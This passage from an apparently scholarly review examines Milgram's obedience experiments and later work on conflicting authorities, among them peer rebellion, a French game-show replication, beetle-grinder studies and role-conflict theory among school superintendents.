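Distance may matter simply because volunteers feared confronting the experimenter in person. Russell and Künstler think this fear led many to continue, a reinterpretation that Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) describe as promising in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. An average of 11.25% of volunteers went to the end in versions where they could stop without a direct confrontation, compared with 54.61% in versions where they could not.

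In Experiment 16, the experimenter who wanted to continue was in the room, and the one who wanted to stop was behind a wall. It was easier to ignore a voice than to have an unpleasant scene with a scientist. Volunteers found it much easier to defy an ordinary man. They stayed polite when they defied an experimenter, but when the ordinary man in Experiment 13 tried to take over the shocks himself, five of the 16 volunteers who had refused him used force on him or the machine. One of them, a large man, threw him into a corner of the laboratory.

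This explanation accounts for Experiments 12, 14 and 16 without any theory of rank. It fits Experiment 15 less well, because stopping there also meant defying a scientist face to face, and nearly everyone stopped, though they had another scientist's permission. The two averages also call for some caution, because Künstler compared versions whose results had been public for decades, and someone had to judge which versions involved a clash.

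### Position without a title

Other versions give better evidence that authority depends on position as well as title. In one, the experimenter was still the same scientist from the same university, but he left the laboratory and gave his orders by telephone. Nine of 40 volunteers went to the end. Pasqual Gino, a water inspector who continued to 450 volts, rang the experimenter repeatedly and later said he had been nervous because the experimenter wasn't there.

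The archive also contains a version, missing from the book, in which an ordinary man with no title received authority to choose the shock levels when the experimenter had to leave. Haslam and colleagues report that 11 of 20 volunteers went to the end. Only 4 of 20 did so in Experiment 13, where a similar man merely proposed the levels. Haslam and colleagues attribute that low figure mainly to the lack of a definite instruction from the experimenter. Whatever the reason for the difference, 11 in 20 is hard to reconcile with Milgram's statement that orders from outside authority "lose all force".

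Mr. March sat at the experimenter's desk, but nobody followed him, so sitting there was not enough to give him authority. The experimenter had given the job to the man whom 11 people did follow. In Experiment 16, the two experimenters flipped a coin in front of the volunteer to decide which of them would run the session.

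## Does disagreement between authorities stop escalation more than other dissent?

An escalation is a series of steps, each slightly more serious than the last, that someone tells a person to keep taking. In Milgram's experiment, each switch was 15 volts above the one before, and the volunteer had reached the tenth switch by the time the two experimenters disagreed. Escalation may keep people going for reasons that have little to do with who gives the orders.

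### Why small steps might carry people along

Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, describe the process as "multiple foot-in-the-door", after the sales technique of winning a small concession to make the next one easier. Someone who has agreed to give 15 volts has little reason to refuse 30, because the two are so similar, and the same is true of each later switch. Someone who refused at 210 volts would also face the awkward question of why 195 had been acceptable. One of Milgram's obedient volunteers told an interviewer that at 195 or 210 volts he had said it was time to stop, but he continued to 450.

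There is little evidence for this explanation. Grzyb and Doliński wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a Milgram-style experiment. They later tested it in two studies, reported in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), and neither seems to have supported it.

Small steps are not enough by themselves to get people to give high shocks. In one of Milgram's versions, the volunteers used the same machine but could choose any shock. Their highest shocks averaged 82.5 volts, compared with 368 volts when an experimenter gave orders. This isn't a perfect test, because volunteers who were free to choose could also lower the shock.

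If small steps do make it somewhat harder to quit, the effect should be weakest when something new happens. A volunteer who quits because the learner has just demanded to leave doesn't have to explain why he gave the previous shock. Quitting two switches later is harder, because the learner had already made that demand when he pressed the last one. A disagreement between authorities could therefore have more effect at some steps than at others.

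### Why 150 volts stands out

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports the shock level at which each of 40 volunteers in a baseline version stopped. One quit before 150 volts and six quit at 150, when the learner first demanded to be let out. Only seven more quit over the next 20 switches, and the remaining 26 went to the end.

About 15% of those who reached 150 volts quit there, and 26 of the 33 who went further (79%) never quit. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, used that 79% to make the experiment less harmful. He took 70 adults only as far as the 150-volt protest and estimated from Milgram's figures what they would have done next. Obedience was only slightly lower than in the 1960s.

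In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Packer also compared the eight versions. Versions in which more people quit at 150 volts had less obedience overall. Quitting at other voltages showed no such relationship. Packer inferred that the people who disobeyed thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders. They may have treated the learner's demand somewhat like an order from a second authority.

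The learner's rights may not fully explain why participants stopped at 150 volts. Obedience fell only modestly even when the learner had reserved the right to leave beforehand. The demand at 150 volts was also his first vehement protest, so it may have stood out because it was new. Packer's finding that growing expressions of pain made little difference is consistent with both explanations.

### Peers, absent experimenters and missing orders

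Haslam and colleagues assembled counts that allow a rough comparison between disagreeing authorities and other kinds of disruption. The learner also protested in all of these versions.

| What changed | Who still told the volunteer to raise the shocks | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: only the learner objected | Experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | A recording | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
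| Experimenter left a telephone number | Experimenter, from elsewhere | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagreed (part B) | One of the two experimenters | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers kept proposing higher shocks | Nobody with authority | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused | Experimenter in the room | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Volunteer chose the shocks alone | Nobody | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

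By this measure, the results don't reliably rank disagreement between authorities against rebellion by two peers. The rebellious peers appeared more effective, at 4 in 40 compared with 4 in 20 for the disagreeing authorities, but a difference this large would turn up by chance about four times in ten. Using the published zero for Experiment 15 instead of part B puts the disagreeing authorities ahead, but that difference would also turn up by chance about three times in ten.

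The lowest figure comes from the version in which no one ordered an increase. In the regression by Haslam and colleagues, having no such order cut the odds of going to the end to about a sixteenth, the largest effect they found. Peers who refused cut the odds to about a twelfth, and an experimenter who left cut them to about a third. Most volunteers evidently did not much want to raise the shocks, so anything that removed or weakened the order could stop them. Even when two fellow teachers pushed for more, only 7 of 40 went along. In that version, the lowest of the three proposals set the shock, so each volunteer could hold it down by himself.

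### What happened after each peer refused

The final counts don't show that volunteers stopped sooner in some versions than in others. In the version with rebellious peers, one accomplice read the words, another told the learner whether he was right, and the volunteer gave the shocks. After the 150-volt shock, the first accomplice said he would not go on and took a seat elsewhere in the room. The experimenter had the volunteer take over the reading. After 210 volts, the second accomplice also left his chair, saying that he wasn't willing to shock the learner against his will.

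When the first accomplice refused, only three of the 39 volunteers still taking part stopped, compared with six at the same voltage in the baseline. Nine more stopped over the next three switches. When the second accomplice refused, 12 of the remaining 27 stopped. In Experiment 15, 18 of 19 volunteers stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed.

Disagreement between authorities stopped people much faster than one peer's refusal did, and faster than when a second peer also refused. But the accomplices acting as peers only said that they themselves were quitting, while the dissenting experimenter told the volunteer to stop. Some of the difference may come from being told to stop rather than seeing someone else quit. Milgram ran no version in which a peer told the volunteer to stop, or in which one experimenter quit without telling the volunteer to do the same.

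The peers' influence also lasted. Of the 15 volunteers who kept going after both peers had refused, 11 (73%) quit later, compared with 6 of the 32 (19%) who got past the same point in the baseline. This happened even though the 15 should have been unusually obedient, since they had already resisted the example of two peers.

Milgram suggested several reasons for the effect, including that the two rebels stayed in the laboratory, so every further shock earned their disapproval. One volunteer who quit at 210 volts said he hadn't wanted to look callous in front of them. Another man, who obeyed to the end, worried that he looked like "a real Simon Legree", the slave owner in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, but finished because he felt the experimenter needed someone to complete the work. The effect might have faded if the rebels had gone home, but Milgram didn't test this. The volunteers' own accounts are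 not much help, because 27 of the 36 who defied the experimenter said they would have done so without the rebels' example, yet only 14 of 40 defied him in the baseline.

### A quarrel on a French game show

In April 2009, the French researchers Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé moved Milgram's procedure to a television studio for a documentary about the dangers of reality TV. They wanted to know whether people would obey someone whose authority came from television rather than science. They also staged something close to a dispute between two people in charge (*The prescriptive power of the television host*, 2012).

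For *Une transposition du paradigme d'obéissance de Milgram à la télévision* (Courbet, Oberlé and Beauvois, 2011), a recruitment company emailed 13,000 people, and about 2,600 replied. The researchers excluded anyone who had been on a game show. They invited 80 people from the Paris area, paid them €40 each and later dropped four who already knew of Milgram's work. The remaining 76, who could win nothing themselves, believed they were helping to test a pilot for a game show in which future contestants would play for a million euros.

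A supposed producer met each participant together with another player, who was an actor, and rigged the draw so that the participant became the questioner. The host, a weather forecaster on national television, was on stage with a live audience of about 100 and a comedian who led the applause. The actor sat strapped into a chair in a closed chamber and had to remember 27 word pairs, of which he got 24 wrong. For each mistake, the questioner had to pull a lever to give him a shock 20 volts stronger than the last, up to 460 volts.

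From 80 volts the questioner heard recorded grunts, then cries of pain with demands to stop, then screams, and after 420 volts, silence. The host had five prods for anyone who hesitated. Four resembled Milgram's. For the fifth, the host asked what the audience thought, and the audience called for the game to continue. Seven in ten questioners laughed at the first complaint, and some later tried to cheat by stressing the right answer as they read it out.

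The share who gave the 460-volt shock varied with the condition:

- Standard game: 26 of 32 (81%)
- A production assistant asked for the game to stop: 14 of 19 (74%)
- The players expected the pilot to go on air: 13 of 18 (72%)
- The host left the stage at 80 volts: 2 of 7 (29%)

In the second condition, the assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and asked for the game to end because it was too immoral. The host dismissed her request and carried on. The researchers had expected this to produce disobedience. When they saw during filming that it didn't, they added the condition in which the host left and assigned the few remaining participants to it.

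It is debatable how far the assistant counts as an authority. Beauvois and colleagues didn't think of her as one, and they labelled the condition "social support" and compared it with Milgram's rebellious peers. But a questioner would have seen someone who worked on the programme and had a reason to be there. Courbet, Beauvois and colleagues (2014), in *Oui, la TV représente bien un pouvoir et même une autorité sociale*, call her the producer's assistant. Questioners asked to divide 100 points of responsibility for what had happened gave the producer about 40 and the host only 19, so someone who seemed to speak for the producer might have outranked the host.

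Nothing in these accounts suggests that she spoke for him. She made a request, and the host overruled her in front of everyone without consulting anybody. The producer, who had met the questioner and explained the game, didn't appear. She is best described as a junior member of the production staff with no recognised right to end the game. At most, this was a conflict between authorities of unequal standing, and the host's reaction showed the questioner who ranked higher. If the producer had walked on and told them to stop, the result would be much better evidence of how people respond to competing authorities.

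Obedience was about 8 percentage points lower with the assistant than without her. With groups this small, the result is compatible with a moderate true fall of up to about 30 points, but not with a fall of more than 50 points, as Milgram's two peers produced. Obedience also didn't differ reliably between the assistant condition (74%) and the one in which the host left (29%), despite the large gap.

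Beauvois and colleagues found this result troubling and wondered whether people had become more obedient since the 1960s. They noted that Burger had also used an accomplice who refused to continue, with no great effect. Milgram's figures suggest a simpler explanation. One peer's refusal did little at first in 1962 either, and the large effect came after a second person had refused and both had stayed in the room. Burger used a single accomplice and ended his sessions at 150 volts, so he couldn't have seen an effect that built up later. The French assistant was also alone, and the researchers don't say whether she stayed in sight after the host dismissed her.

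Her timing may also have mattered. She intervened at 120 volts, only two switches after the first complaint. If the recording followed Milgram's script, the contestant had not yet asked to be released, so she objected before the point at which people are most ready to quit, whereas Milgram's experimenters disagreed at that point. This is the closest thing to a comparison between an early and a late dispute, but the two studies differ in too many other ways, including the dissenter's rank, to show an effect of timing.

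### Repeating the order to go on

An authority who meets opposition can repeat the order. In the three game-show conditions where the host stayed, 16 questioners resisted long enough to hear the fifth prod, and only one of them went on to the end. Most of the obedient questioners had needed only two or three prods.

*Shock Treatment* reports a similar pattern in a restaging of Milgram's experiments with professional actors, who had developed a character beforehand but did not know what would happen. Ten participants heard Milgram's last prod, that they had no choice. Nine stopped immediately, and several retorted that they did have a choice.

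In all these procedures, people hear the later prods only after resisting several times, so the most reluctant people receive the most orders. The wording also changes from one prod to the next. The results therefore don't establish that repeating an order makes people refuse. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter would have to randomly assign how many times each person hears the same order.

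### Counting refusals with real shocks

Emilie Caspar has developed a method that could support experiments of this kind without an actor pretending to be in pain. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. One member of each pair gave the other real, mildly painful shocks, and then they swapped roles. Each person helped set the strength of the shocks they would receive, and both signed consent forms in front of each other.

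The volunteer giving the shocks sat alone, watched the other person's hand on live video and heard recorded orders through headphones. Of 96 orders, 64 were to give a shock and 32 were not to. The shocks' strength stayed the same throughout. Caspar counted how often each person refused an order to give a shock, so someone could refuse a third of these orders and obey the rest. Milgram's obedience rate doesn't capture this kind of compromise.

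Volunteers refused 20% of the orders to shock when Caspar had given them a scientific reason for the task, and 43% when she had given none. A payment of five cents per shock reduced refusals from 45% to 25%. In four of the six groups, volunteers also had a session in which they could choose whether to shock. They gave shocks on 32% of those trials, compared with 68% under orders, so orders increased harm even without any escalation. In Caspar's earlier studies with a similar method, only 27 of about 800 people had disobeyed at all.

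Nobody withdrew, and the vast majority reported no negative feelings. When Grzyb and Doliński told teachers in a Milgram-type study that they would be the learner next, obedience stayed the same, which suggests that the prospect of swapping places doesn't explain why so many refused here. Volunteers who gave shocks second tended to refuse about as often as their partners had (a correlation of 0.51), which hints at peer influence. They may have followed their partners' example, or they may have treated their partners as they had just been treated.

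There was only one experimenter, however, so Caspar's results don't bear directly on conflicts between authorities.

### Timing and persistence

Nobody seems to have compared conflicts between authorities that begin at the outset with ones that begin midway. If escalating in small steps helps keep volunteers going, an early dispute should stop more of them, because they have not yet given any shocks they would have to justify. If the learner's protests matter more, an early dispute should stop fewer, because the learner has not yet protested.

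Researchers also don't know whether an authority's objection still influences people after he leaves. No one has randomly varied how often the other authority repeats the order to continue after the two disagree.

Caspar's method could be adapted to test all of this. A second experimenter could object through the headphones, starting at either the first trial or the fiftieth, and then fall silent or keep objecting while the first experimenter repeated the order a fixed number of times. Each volunteer would make dozens of decisions instead of one. However, a study of escalation would also need shocks that grow stronger, and the volunteers' own pain thresholds would limit the increase to a narrow range.

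## Why do people stop when authorities disagree?

Nearly all of Milgram's volunteers stopped when his two experimenters contradicted each other. Contradictory orders may leave people unable to act, a quarrel between scientists may make them care less about the science, or one scientist's objection may let them do what they already wanted to do. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other in a conflict between authorities, so most of the evidence comes from studies of people facing one authority.

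### Waiting for a coherent order

Milgram's explanation starts with an analogy to simple automata that each look after themselves. To live side by side, they need an inhibitor that keeps them from destroying one another. Milgram thought conscience does this in humans. To work together in a hierarchy, each automaton must also give up some control to a coordinator, whose instructions bypass the inhibitor. Milgram called the human version of this change a shift into the agentic state, in which people see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and not as responsible for what they do.

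The shift happens only when a person sees someone as being in charge. Milgram listed the absence of competing authorities among the things that showed a volunteer who that was. Once the volunteer is in the agentic state, "binding factors" keep him there, such as his promise to help and the embarrassment of defying a scientist to his face. Strain, for instance from the learner's cries, pulls the other way. Let *B* stand for the binding factors, *s* for the strain and *r* for whatever relieves it, such as looking away. In Milgram's formula, a person obeys when

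*B* > *s* − *r*

and disobeys when *B* is the smaller. He gave no way to measure any of these quantities, so the formula is only shorthand.

On this theory, two contradictory orders leave the volunteer willing to obey but with no single instruction to follow. He looks for the higher-ranking experimenter, and if he can't find one, he does nothing. The content of the orders should make no difference, so people should stop just as readily when the task is harmless. They should also start again once one person is clearly in charge. That last prediction may already have failed. In part B of Experiment 15, only four of the 20 volunteers went to the end. If that part began with one experimenter giving way, about 12 should have done so, as in the baseline.

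When the hierarchy breaks down, people might leave the agentic state and return to their own judgement, and they would then stop because of their conscience. Milgram wrote as though action simply halts. This softer version keeps most of his theory without predicting that people would freeze over a harmless task.

### Losing faith in the experiment

*Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) rejected the idea that volunteers had handed over responsibility. Its theory, engaged followership, holds that people follow an authority because they identify with it and its purpose. (This is Alexander Haslam, not Nick Haslam, who led the reanalysis of Milgram's archive.) *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) describes the volunteer as torn between the experimenter and the learner. He continues if he identifies more strongly with the science than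 with the learner.

Reicher and his co-authors developed the theory for one scientist and one learner, but it can be extended to two scientists. If they disagree about whether the experiment should go on, it's no longer clear which of them represents science. The volunteer then identifies less with the experiment but no less with the learner, so he stops. A disagreement about the research should therefore make volunteers more likely to stop than a disagreement about something unrelated, such as who locks up the lab.

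The printed transcript of Experiment 15 is hard to reconcile with this account. The experimenter who wanted to continue appealed to science, while his colleague talked about the learner's pain. If volunteers followed whoever spoke for science, some should have continued. A defender of the account could reply that the first experimenter stopped representing science once his colleague contradicted him. That is plausible, but Milgram did not measure identification, so his results can't confirm it.

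### Permission to stop

According to the permission explanation, the dissenting experimenter lets people do what most of them already want to do. Grzyb and Dolinski think volunteers want to avoid both harming the learner and disappointing the experimenter by refusing. An experimenter who tells them to stop makes the second much easier to bear, and he is responsible if the evening's data are ruined. In Milgram's formula, the binding factors (*B*) weaken while the learner's cries continue to cause strain. These factors can therefore explain the result without an agentic state.

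If people stop because the disagreement lets them do what they already wanted, the share who stop should be close to the share who would stop if the choice were theirs. Milgram's figures fit this, since 39 of the 40 volunteers who chose the shocks themselves never reached 450 volts. So does his remark that the two-experimenter scene was less strained than expected. He counted contradictory demands as a source of strain, so a second experimenter should have made volunteers more tense, unless the halt was a relief. Volunteers' frantic questions about which experimenter was senior fit less well, although a volunteer might have asked to make sure the man letting him off had the authority to do so.

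Permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it. A fellow volunteer can show that refusing is possible but can't release anyone from a promise to the experimenter. This may be why one peer's refusal had little immediate effect in Milgram's laboratory, while an experimenter's order to stop made participants stop at once.

### Ordering people to kill beetles

The best evidence that permission matters comes from two experiments with a coffee grinder, reported in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023). The researchers told participants that the study was about what destruction feels like. Participants ground coffee beans and then received seven live flour beetles to drop into the grinder and shred one at a time. A hidden compartment caught the beetles unharmed, and none of the participants questioned in the second experiment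 said they had suspected this.

The experimenter told one group to destroy the beetles. He gave the other group almost the same instructions but stressed that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, 22 of 23 people in the instructed group complied, compared with 7 of 22 in the group he reminded of their choice. In the second, 22 of 31 and 11 of 30 complied. Permission to refuse was enough to prevent much of the obedience, even though nobody told the participants to spare the beetles.

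Identification with science does not easily explain this, because the research had the same stated purpose in both groups. The agentic state fits better, since someone who is told that the choice is theirs no longer has an order to carry out. But unlike in Experiment 15, no second authority disputed the permission.

The second experiment does count against the agentic state in another way. After each task, participants rated their responsibility for the destruction on a nine-point scale. Those who complied felt more responsible for the live beetles than for the coffee beans or for dead beetles they shredded later, and many chose the highest rating. Their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose after they apparently killed the beetles, but it stayed steady in people who refused. People who complied under instruction did not report reliably less responsibility than people who complied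 after the reminder, although the latter group had only 11 people.

Götz and colleagues suggest that obedient people feel bound by a shared undertaking with the experimenter and find it hard to let him down. Most participants in the videos from the first experiment seemed to feel obliged to do as he said, and few showed much enthusiasm for his research. If this sense of obligation keeps people going, a second experimenter could plausibly release them from it.

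### Do obedient people hand over responsibility?

Milgram also asked his volunteers to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski still defend the agentic state, arguing that people may blame themselves afterwards for something they didn't feel responsible for at the time. The same caution applies to the beetle ratings, but their argument leaves the theory with little direct evidence for its central claim.

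*Participant Concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality Replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) looked for signs of concern during the procedure. Forty male students tested a computer-generated learner and gave him simulated shocks for his mistakes. Another 20 read out the same kind of word lists with no learner present. The students who faced a learner put more vocal emphasis on the correct answers, apparently to help him, and only six of the 40 asked to quit.

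Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues call this a refutation of the agentic state, which is too strong. Milgram had seen volunteers use the same trick and took it as a sign that they had only partially entered the state. He compared the laboratory version of the state to a light doze. But his theory is very hard to refute if obedience counts as evidence of the agentic state and distress counts as evidence that the state is incomplete.

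*Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, by Robbins, describes a study in which Kaposi and Sumeghy recoded recordings of 136 of Milgram's sessions, from the four conditions closest to the baseline. They found that people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full protocol. For instance, they flipped the switch without first announcing the voltage. Neither obedience nor commitment to the science easily explains this, because someone concerned only with carrying out instructions should have followed all of them, and a volunteer committed to the science also had good reason to follow the procedure.

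In their 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski tried to weaken the agentic state by giving participants some responsibility for the learner's performance. They point out that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and never taught him. In their version, 40 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. Sessions ended at the tenth switch, labelled 150 volts, and the learner never demanded to be released.

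Nine of the 40 participants who had taught the learner refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 examiners. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, and a Bayesian analysis of the same counts favoured no difference by about seven to one. The experimenter had to prod the teachers more often (a median of 0.5 prods against 0, *p* = 0.025), so the teachers may have been more reluctant. Even a clear difference would not have been strong evidence for the agentic state, because Grzyb and Dolinski did not measure how responsible participants felt, and eight minutes of working together could have made participants like the learner more.

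### Does identification predict obedience?

The first systematic evidence for engaged followership came from ratings of Milgram's experiment by people who had not taken part in it. Medical Xpress' *Social identification, not obedience, might motivate unspeakable acts* (2012) reports that 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year students read descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment. For each version, they estimated how much a volunteer would identify with the experimenter and the scientific community, and how much with the learner and the general community. Obedience had been much higher in versions where they expected more identification with the experimenter, and much lower where they expected more with the learner.

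The academics may well have known Milgram's results when they made their estimates. The students had not yet studied them, but someone who reads that the experimenter left the room can easily guess that volunteers felt less attached to him and that fewer obeyed. The correlations may therefore reflect a common-sense idea of what weakens an authority. Reicher and colleagues acknowledged that their method was unorthodox and presented the results as a reason to run experiments that vary identification directly.

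Grzyb and Dolinski object that the experts expected volunteers in one of the baseline versions to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, although nearly two-thirds of those volunteers obeyed. Taken literally, the ratings for that version contradict the theory. The objection is less damaging to the correlation, because the experts could have overestimated identification with the learner in every version and still ranked the versions correctly.

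In *Shock Treatment*, the 2015 restaging, 14 professional actors each went through one of five versions of the procedure. Seven were in the heart-trouble baseline, two were in each of three other versions, and one was in a version with the learner in the same room. Afterwards, they rated how much their characters had identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and how much with the learner.

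Identification with the experimenter minus identification with the learner correlated at 0.56 with the highest shock given. With 14 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.84, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. Identification with the learner had the stronger correlation with the highest shock, at −0.59. Identification with the experimenter correlated at only 0.36, which was not statistically reliable. This weaker correlation is the more relevant one if disagreement between scientists stops people by weakening their identification with science.

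The ratings came afterwards, so an actor whose character had given strong shocks might have concluded that the character must have believed in the research. The actors also knew they were in a staged production. None of the five versions had two experimenters, so the study did not directly test what happens when experimenters disagree.

Other attempts to vary the appeal of the science have had mixed results. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues) reports four studies of whether people follow harmful instructions more readily when the research looks like typical "hard" science, such as neuroscience. Götz and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of framing mostly increases obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski, however, cite a study in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test. *Multiple compliant processes*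 (Hollander and Turowetz, 2018) argues that several processes led Milgram's volunteers to obey, and that engaged followership can't account for them all.

The virtual-reality study also suggests that identifying with science does not necessarily reduce concern for the learner. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues asked some students to list good things about science and things they had in common with scientists. Students who identified more strongly with science gave the learner more help and hesitated longer before shocking him. Volunteers in Experiment 15 may therefore have thought that the experimenter who worried about the learner's pain was the better scientist. That would reconcile engaged followership with the transcript, but it would also make the theory's predictions about such conflicts much less definite.

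### Orders and appeals to science

We can also compare the theories by looking at the prods, since some sound more like orders than others. In Burger's replication, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and none after the fourth. However, only the most reluctant participants heard the later prods.

In *Nothing by mere authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney removed this problem by giving each person only one prod. They asked 100 online volunteers to choose a negative word to describe the people in each of 30 pictures. The first picture showed the Ku Klux Klan, and the groups became steadily more pleasant until the last, a family walking in a park. After each choice, the volunteer saw the same prod, with buttons to continue or stop.

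| Prod | Average number of pictures reached | Reached the last picture |
|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 64% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 56% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 44% |

People who saw the appeal to the experiment got reliably further than those who saw the order. On the stricter measure of reaching the last picture, however, a higher share of people succeeded after the order than after the polite request. The share was lower than after the appeal to the experiment, but that difference could easily be chance. The results show that a reason to continue helps, but not that orders make people disobey, especially as the order appeared above a button that plainly gave people a choice.

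Grzyb and Dolinski similarly argue that, in the laboratory, the fourth prod contradicts the promise that participants can leave whenever they like, so people may be rejecting a false statement more than an order. That certainly applies to their own procedure, in which participants hear at least three times that they may withdraw. They also argue that even a polite request from an authority can sound like an order.

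People in the online task had little reason to resist an appeal to science, because there was no victim and nobody urged them to stop. Götz and colleagues' second prod also cited the purpose of the research, but it persuaded few people to kill beetles. In the first experiment's reminded group, only two of the 17 people who heard it then complied, although the experimenter also repeated that the choice was theirs.

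### An experiment to separate the explanations

When one authority orders a person to stop and another orders them to continue, stopping still obeys one of the orders. A better test would therefore have two equal authorities order different actions that do the same amount of harm.

Caspar's method could be adapted for this by putting an electrode on each of the recipient's hands. The volunteer could press a key to shock the left hand, a key to shock the right, or neither. Two similar experimenters would give the same orders for 20 trials. After that, one would order a shock to the left hand whenever the other ordered one to the right, and neither experimenter would mention stopping.

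A second group would face an ordinary stop–go conflict, in which one experimenter tells them to stop and the other tells them to go on. A third group's keys would switch on a left or right lamp instead of giving shocks, and the experimenters would disagree about which lamp to light. A fourth group would give shocks while the experimenters agreed throughout, to show how many people refuse without any conflict.

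| What the experimenters disagree about | Agentic state | Engaged followership | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to give a shock | Most stop | Most stop | Most stop |
| Which hand to shock | Most stop | Most stop, if the quarrel weakens identification | Most choose a hand |
| Which lamp to light | Most stop | Most choose a lamp | Most choose a lamp |

The permission explanation predicts that most people will choose a hand because nobody has allowed them to stop, and stopping would now mean defying two scientists. Engaged followership predicts that people will stop when someone is getting hurt, but not in the lamp case, where there is no victim to draw their sympathy away from the science. Only the strict version of Milgram's theory predicts that people will freeze in the lamp case.

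The softer version, in which people return to their own conscience, makes the same predictions as engaged followership. To tell them apart, the experimenters would have to ask volunteers, just after the quarrel began, how much they identified with the research and how responsible they felt. They should ask only a random half, because the questions might encourage people to stop.

An experiment would need about 40 people per group, twice as many as Milgram had in Experiment 15, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60% in the share who stop. Some volunteers might still use the disagreement as an excuse and say that they couldn't continue until the experimenters agreed. One experimenter could test whether they were waiting for a clear order or just wanted an excuse by leaving after ten disputed trials and saying that his colleague was now in charge. Volunteers who had only been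 waiting for a clear order should then start again at once.

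## How do people choose between two authorities of similar standing?

Milgram's volunteers had a few seconds to respond to two scientists they would probably never see again. Most people who answer to two authorities have longer to decide and have to keep working with both. Sociologists began to study people in this position closely in the 1950s, mainly by asking them what each authority wanted and how they responded.

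The fullest theory comes from Neal Gross, Ward Mason and Alexander McEachern, whose book *Explorations in Role Analysis* (1958) is about the superintendents who run American school districts. A superintendent works for a school board, leads the teachers, and hears from parents, taxpayers and local politicians. Some of these people expect things of him but can't give him orders. Teachers, for instance, can't order him to seek higher pay for them, though he may think they have a right to expect it. The theory therefore covers more than conflicts between two authorities.

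### Legitimacy, sanctions and outlook

According to Gross and colleagues, someone facing two incompatible demands considers whether each is legitimate, meaning that he feels others have a right to make it, and what sanctions, or penalties, he will face if he refuses it. Rinehart (1961) explains the assumptions behind this in *An Analysis of Selected Role Conflict Variables*. People lean towards meeting legitimate demands, partly because refusing one brings a penalty from within, such as guilt. They also try to keep penalties from others as small as possible.

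People weigh these considerations differently, and Gross and colleagues distinguished three outlooks:

- Someone with a moral outlook looks only at legitimacy. He meets the legitimate demand, compromises if both are legitimate, and does neither if neither is.
- Someone with an expedient outlook looks first at penalties. He meets the demand that is more costly to refuse and compromises if both are costly. Legitimacy guides him only if neither refusal would cost him much.
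- Someone with a mixed outlook gives weight to both and acts on the balance. If legitimacy favours one demand and penalties favour the other, he compromises.

Each of the two demands can be legitimate or not, and backed by strong penalties or not. That makes 16 combinations, and 48 predictions across the three outlooks. The table shows the combinations in which at least one demand is legitimate. Swapping the letters gives their mirror images.

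| Legitimate demands | Strong penalty for refusing | Moral | Expedient | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| A and B | A only | Compromise | A | A |
| A and B | Neither | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| A only | Both | A | Compromise | A |
| A only | A only | A | A | A |
| A only | B only | A | B | Compromise |
| A only | Neither | A | A | A |

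Suppose a school superintendent's board wants him to hold down teachers' pay, while the teachers want him to recommend a large rise. He considers both demands legitimate, but only the board can penalize him for refusing. It can dismiss him, while the teachers can do little more than complain.

Suppose the teachers' and the school board's demands are equally legitimate. A superintendent with a moral outlook considers only legitimacy, so he recommends a pay rise between the two. An expedient superintendent sides with the board because defying it could get him dismissed. One with a mixed outlook considers both legitimacy and the risk of dismissal, and he also sides with the board because only the risk favors one side.

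When two legitimate authorities have equal power to punish, or none, the theory predicts that everyone will compromise. It assumes that a tolerable compromise exists, which was doubtful for the nurse with the blood-thinning drip.

### The superintendents of Massachusetts

Gross and colleagues interviewed 105 superintendents in Massachusetts about four matters on which people commonly wanted different things from them:

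- whether to hire and promote teachers on merit alone
- how to divide their time outside office hours
- whether to recommend higher salaries for teachers
- whether educational needs or the available money should come first in the budget

The interviewers asked each superintendent what different people and groups expected of him, whether they had a right to expect it, how they would react if he did something else, and what he actually did. They used separate questions about his duties to identify his outlook. They classed him as moral if he described most duties as things he "absolutely must" or "absolutely must not" do, and as expedient if he spoke more often of preferences.

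Of a possible 420 cases, 291 were usable cases of conflict. In 264 of these (91%), the theory correctly predicted what the superintendent said he had done.

Much simpler rules also did fairly well. Rinehart reports what Gross and colleagues found when they ignored people's outlook. A rule based only on penalties was right in 87%, 79%, 75% and 87% of cases in the four situations. A rule based only on legitimacy was right more than 80% of the time in one situation, about two-thirds of the time in two others, and 27% of the time in the fourth. Combining penalties and legitimacy without outlook was no more accurate than using penalties alone.

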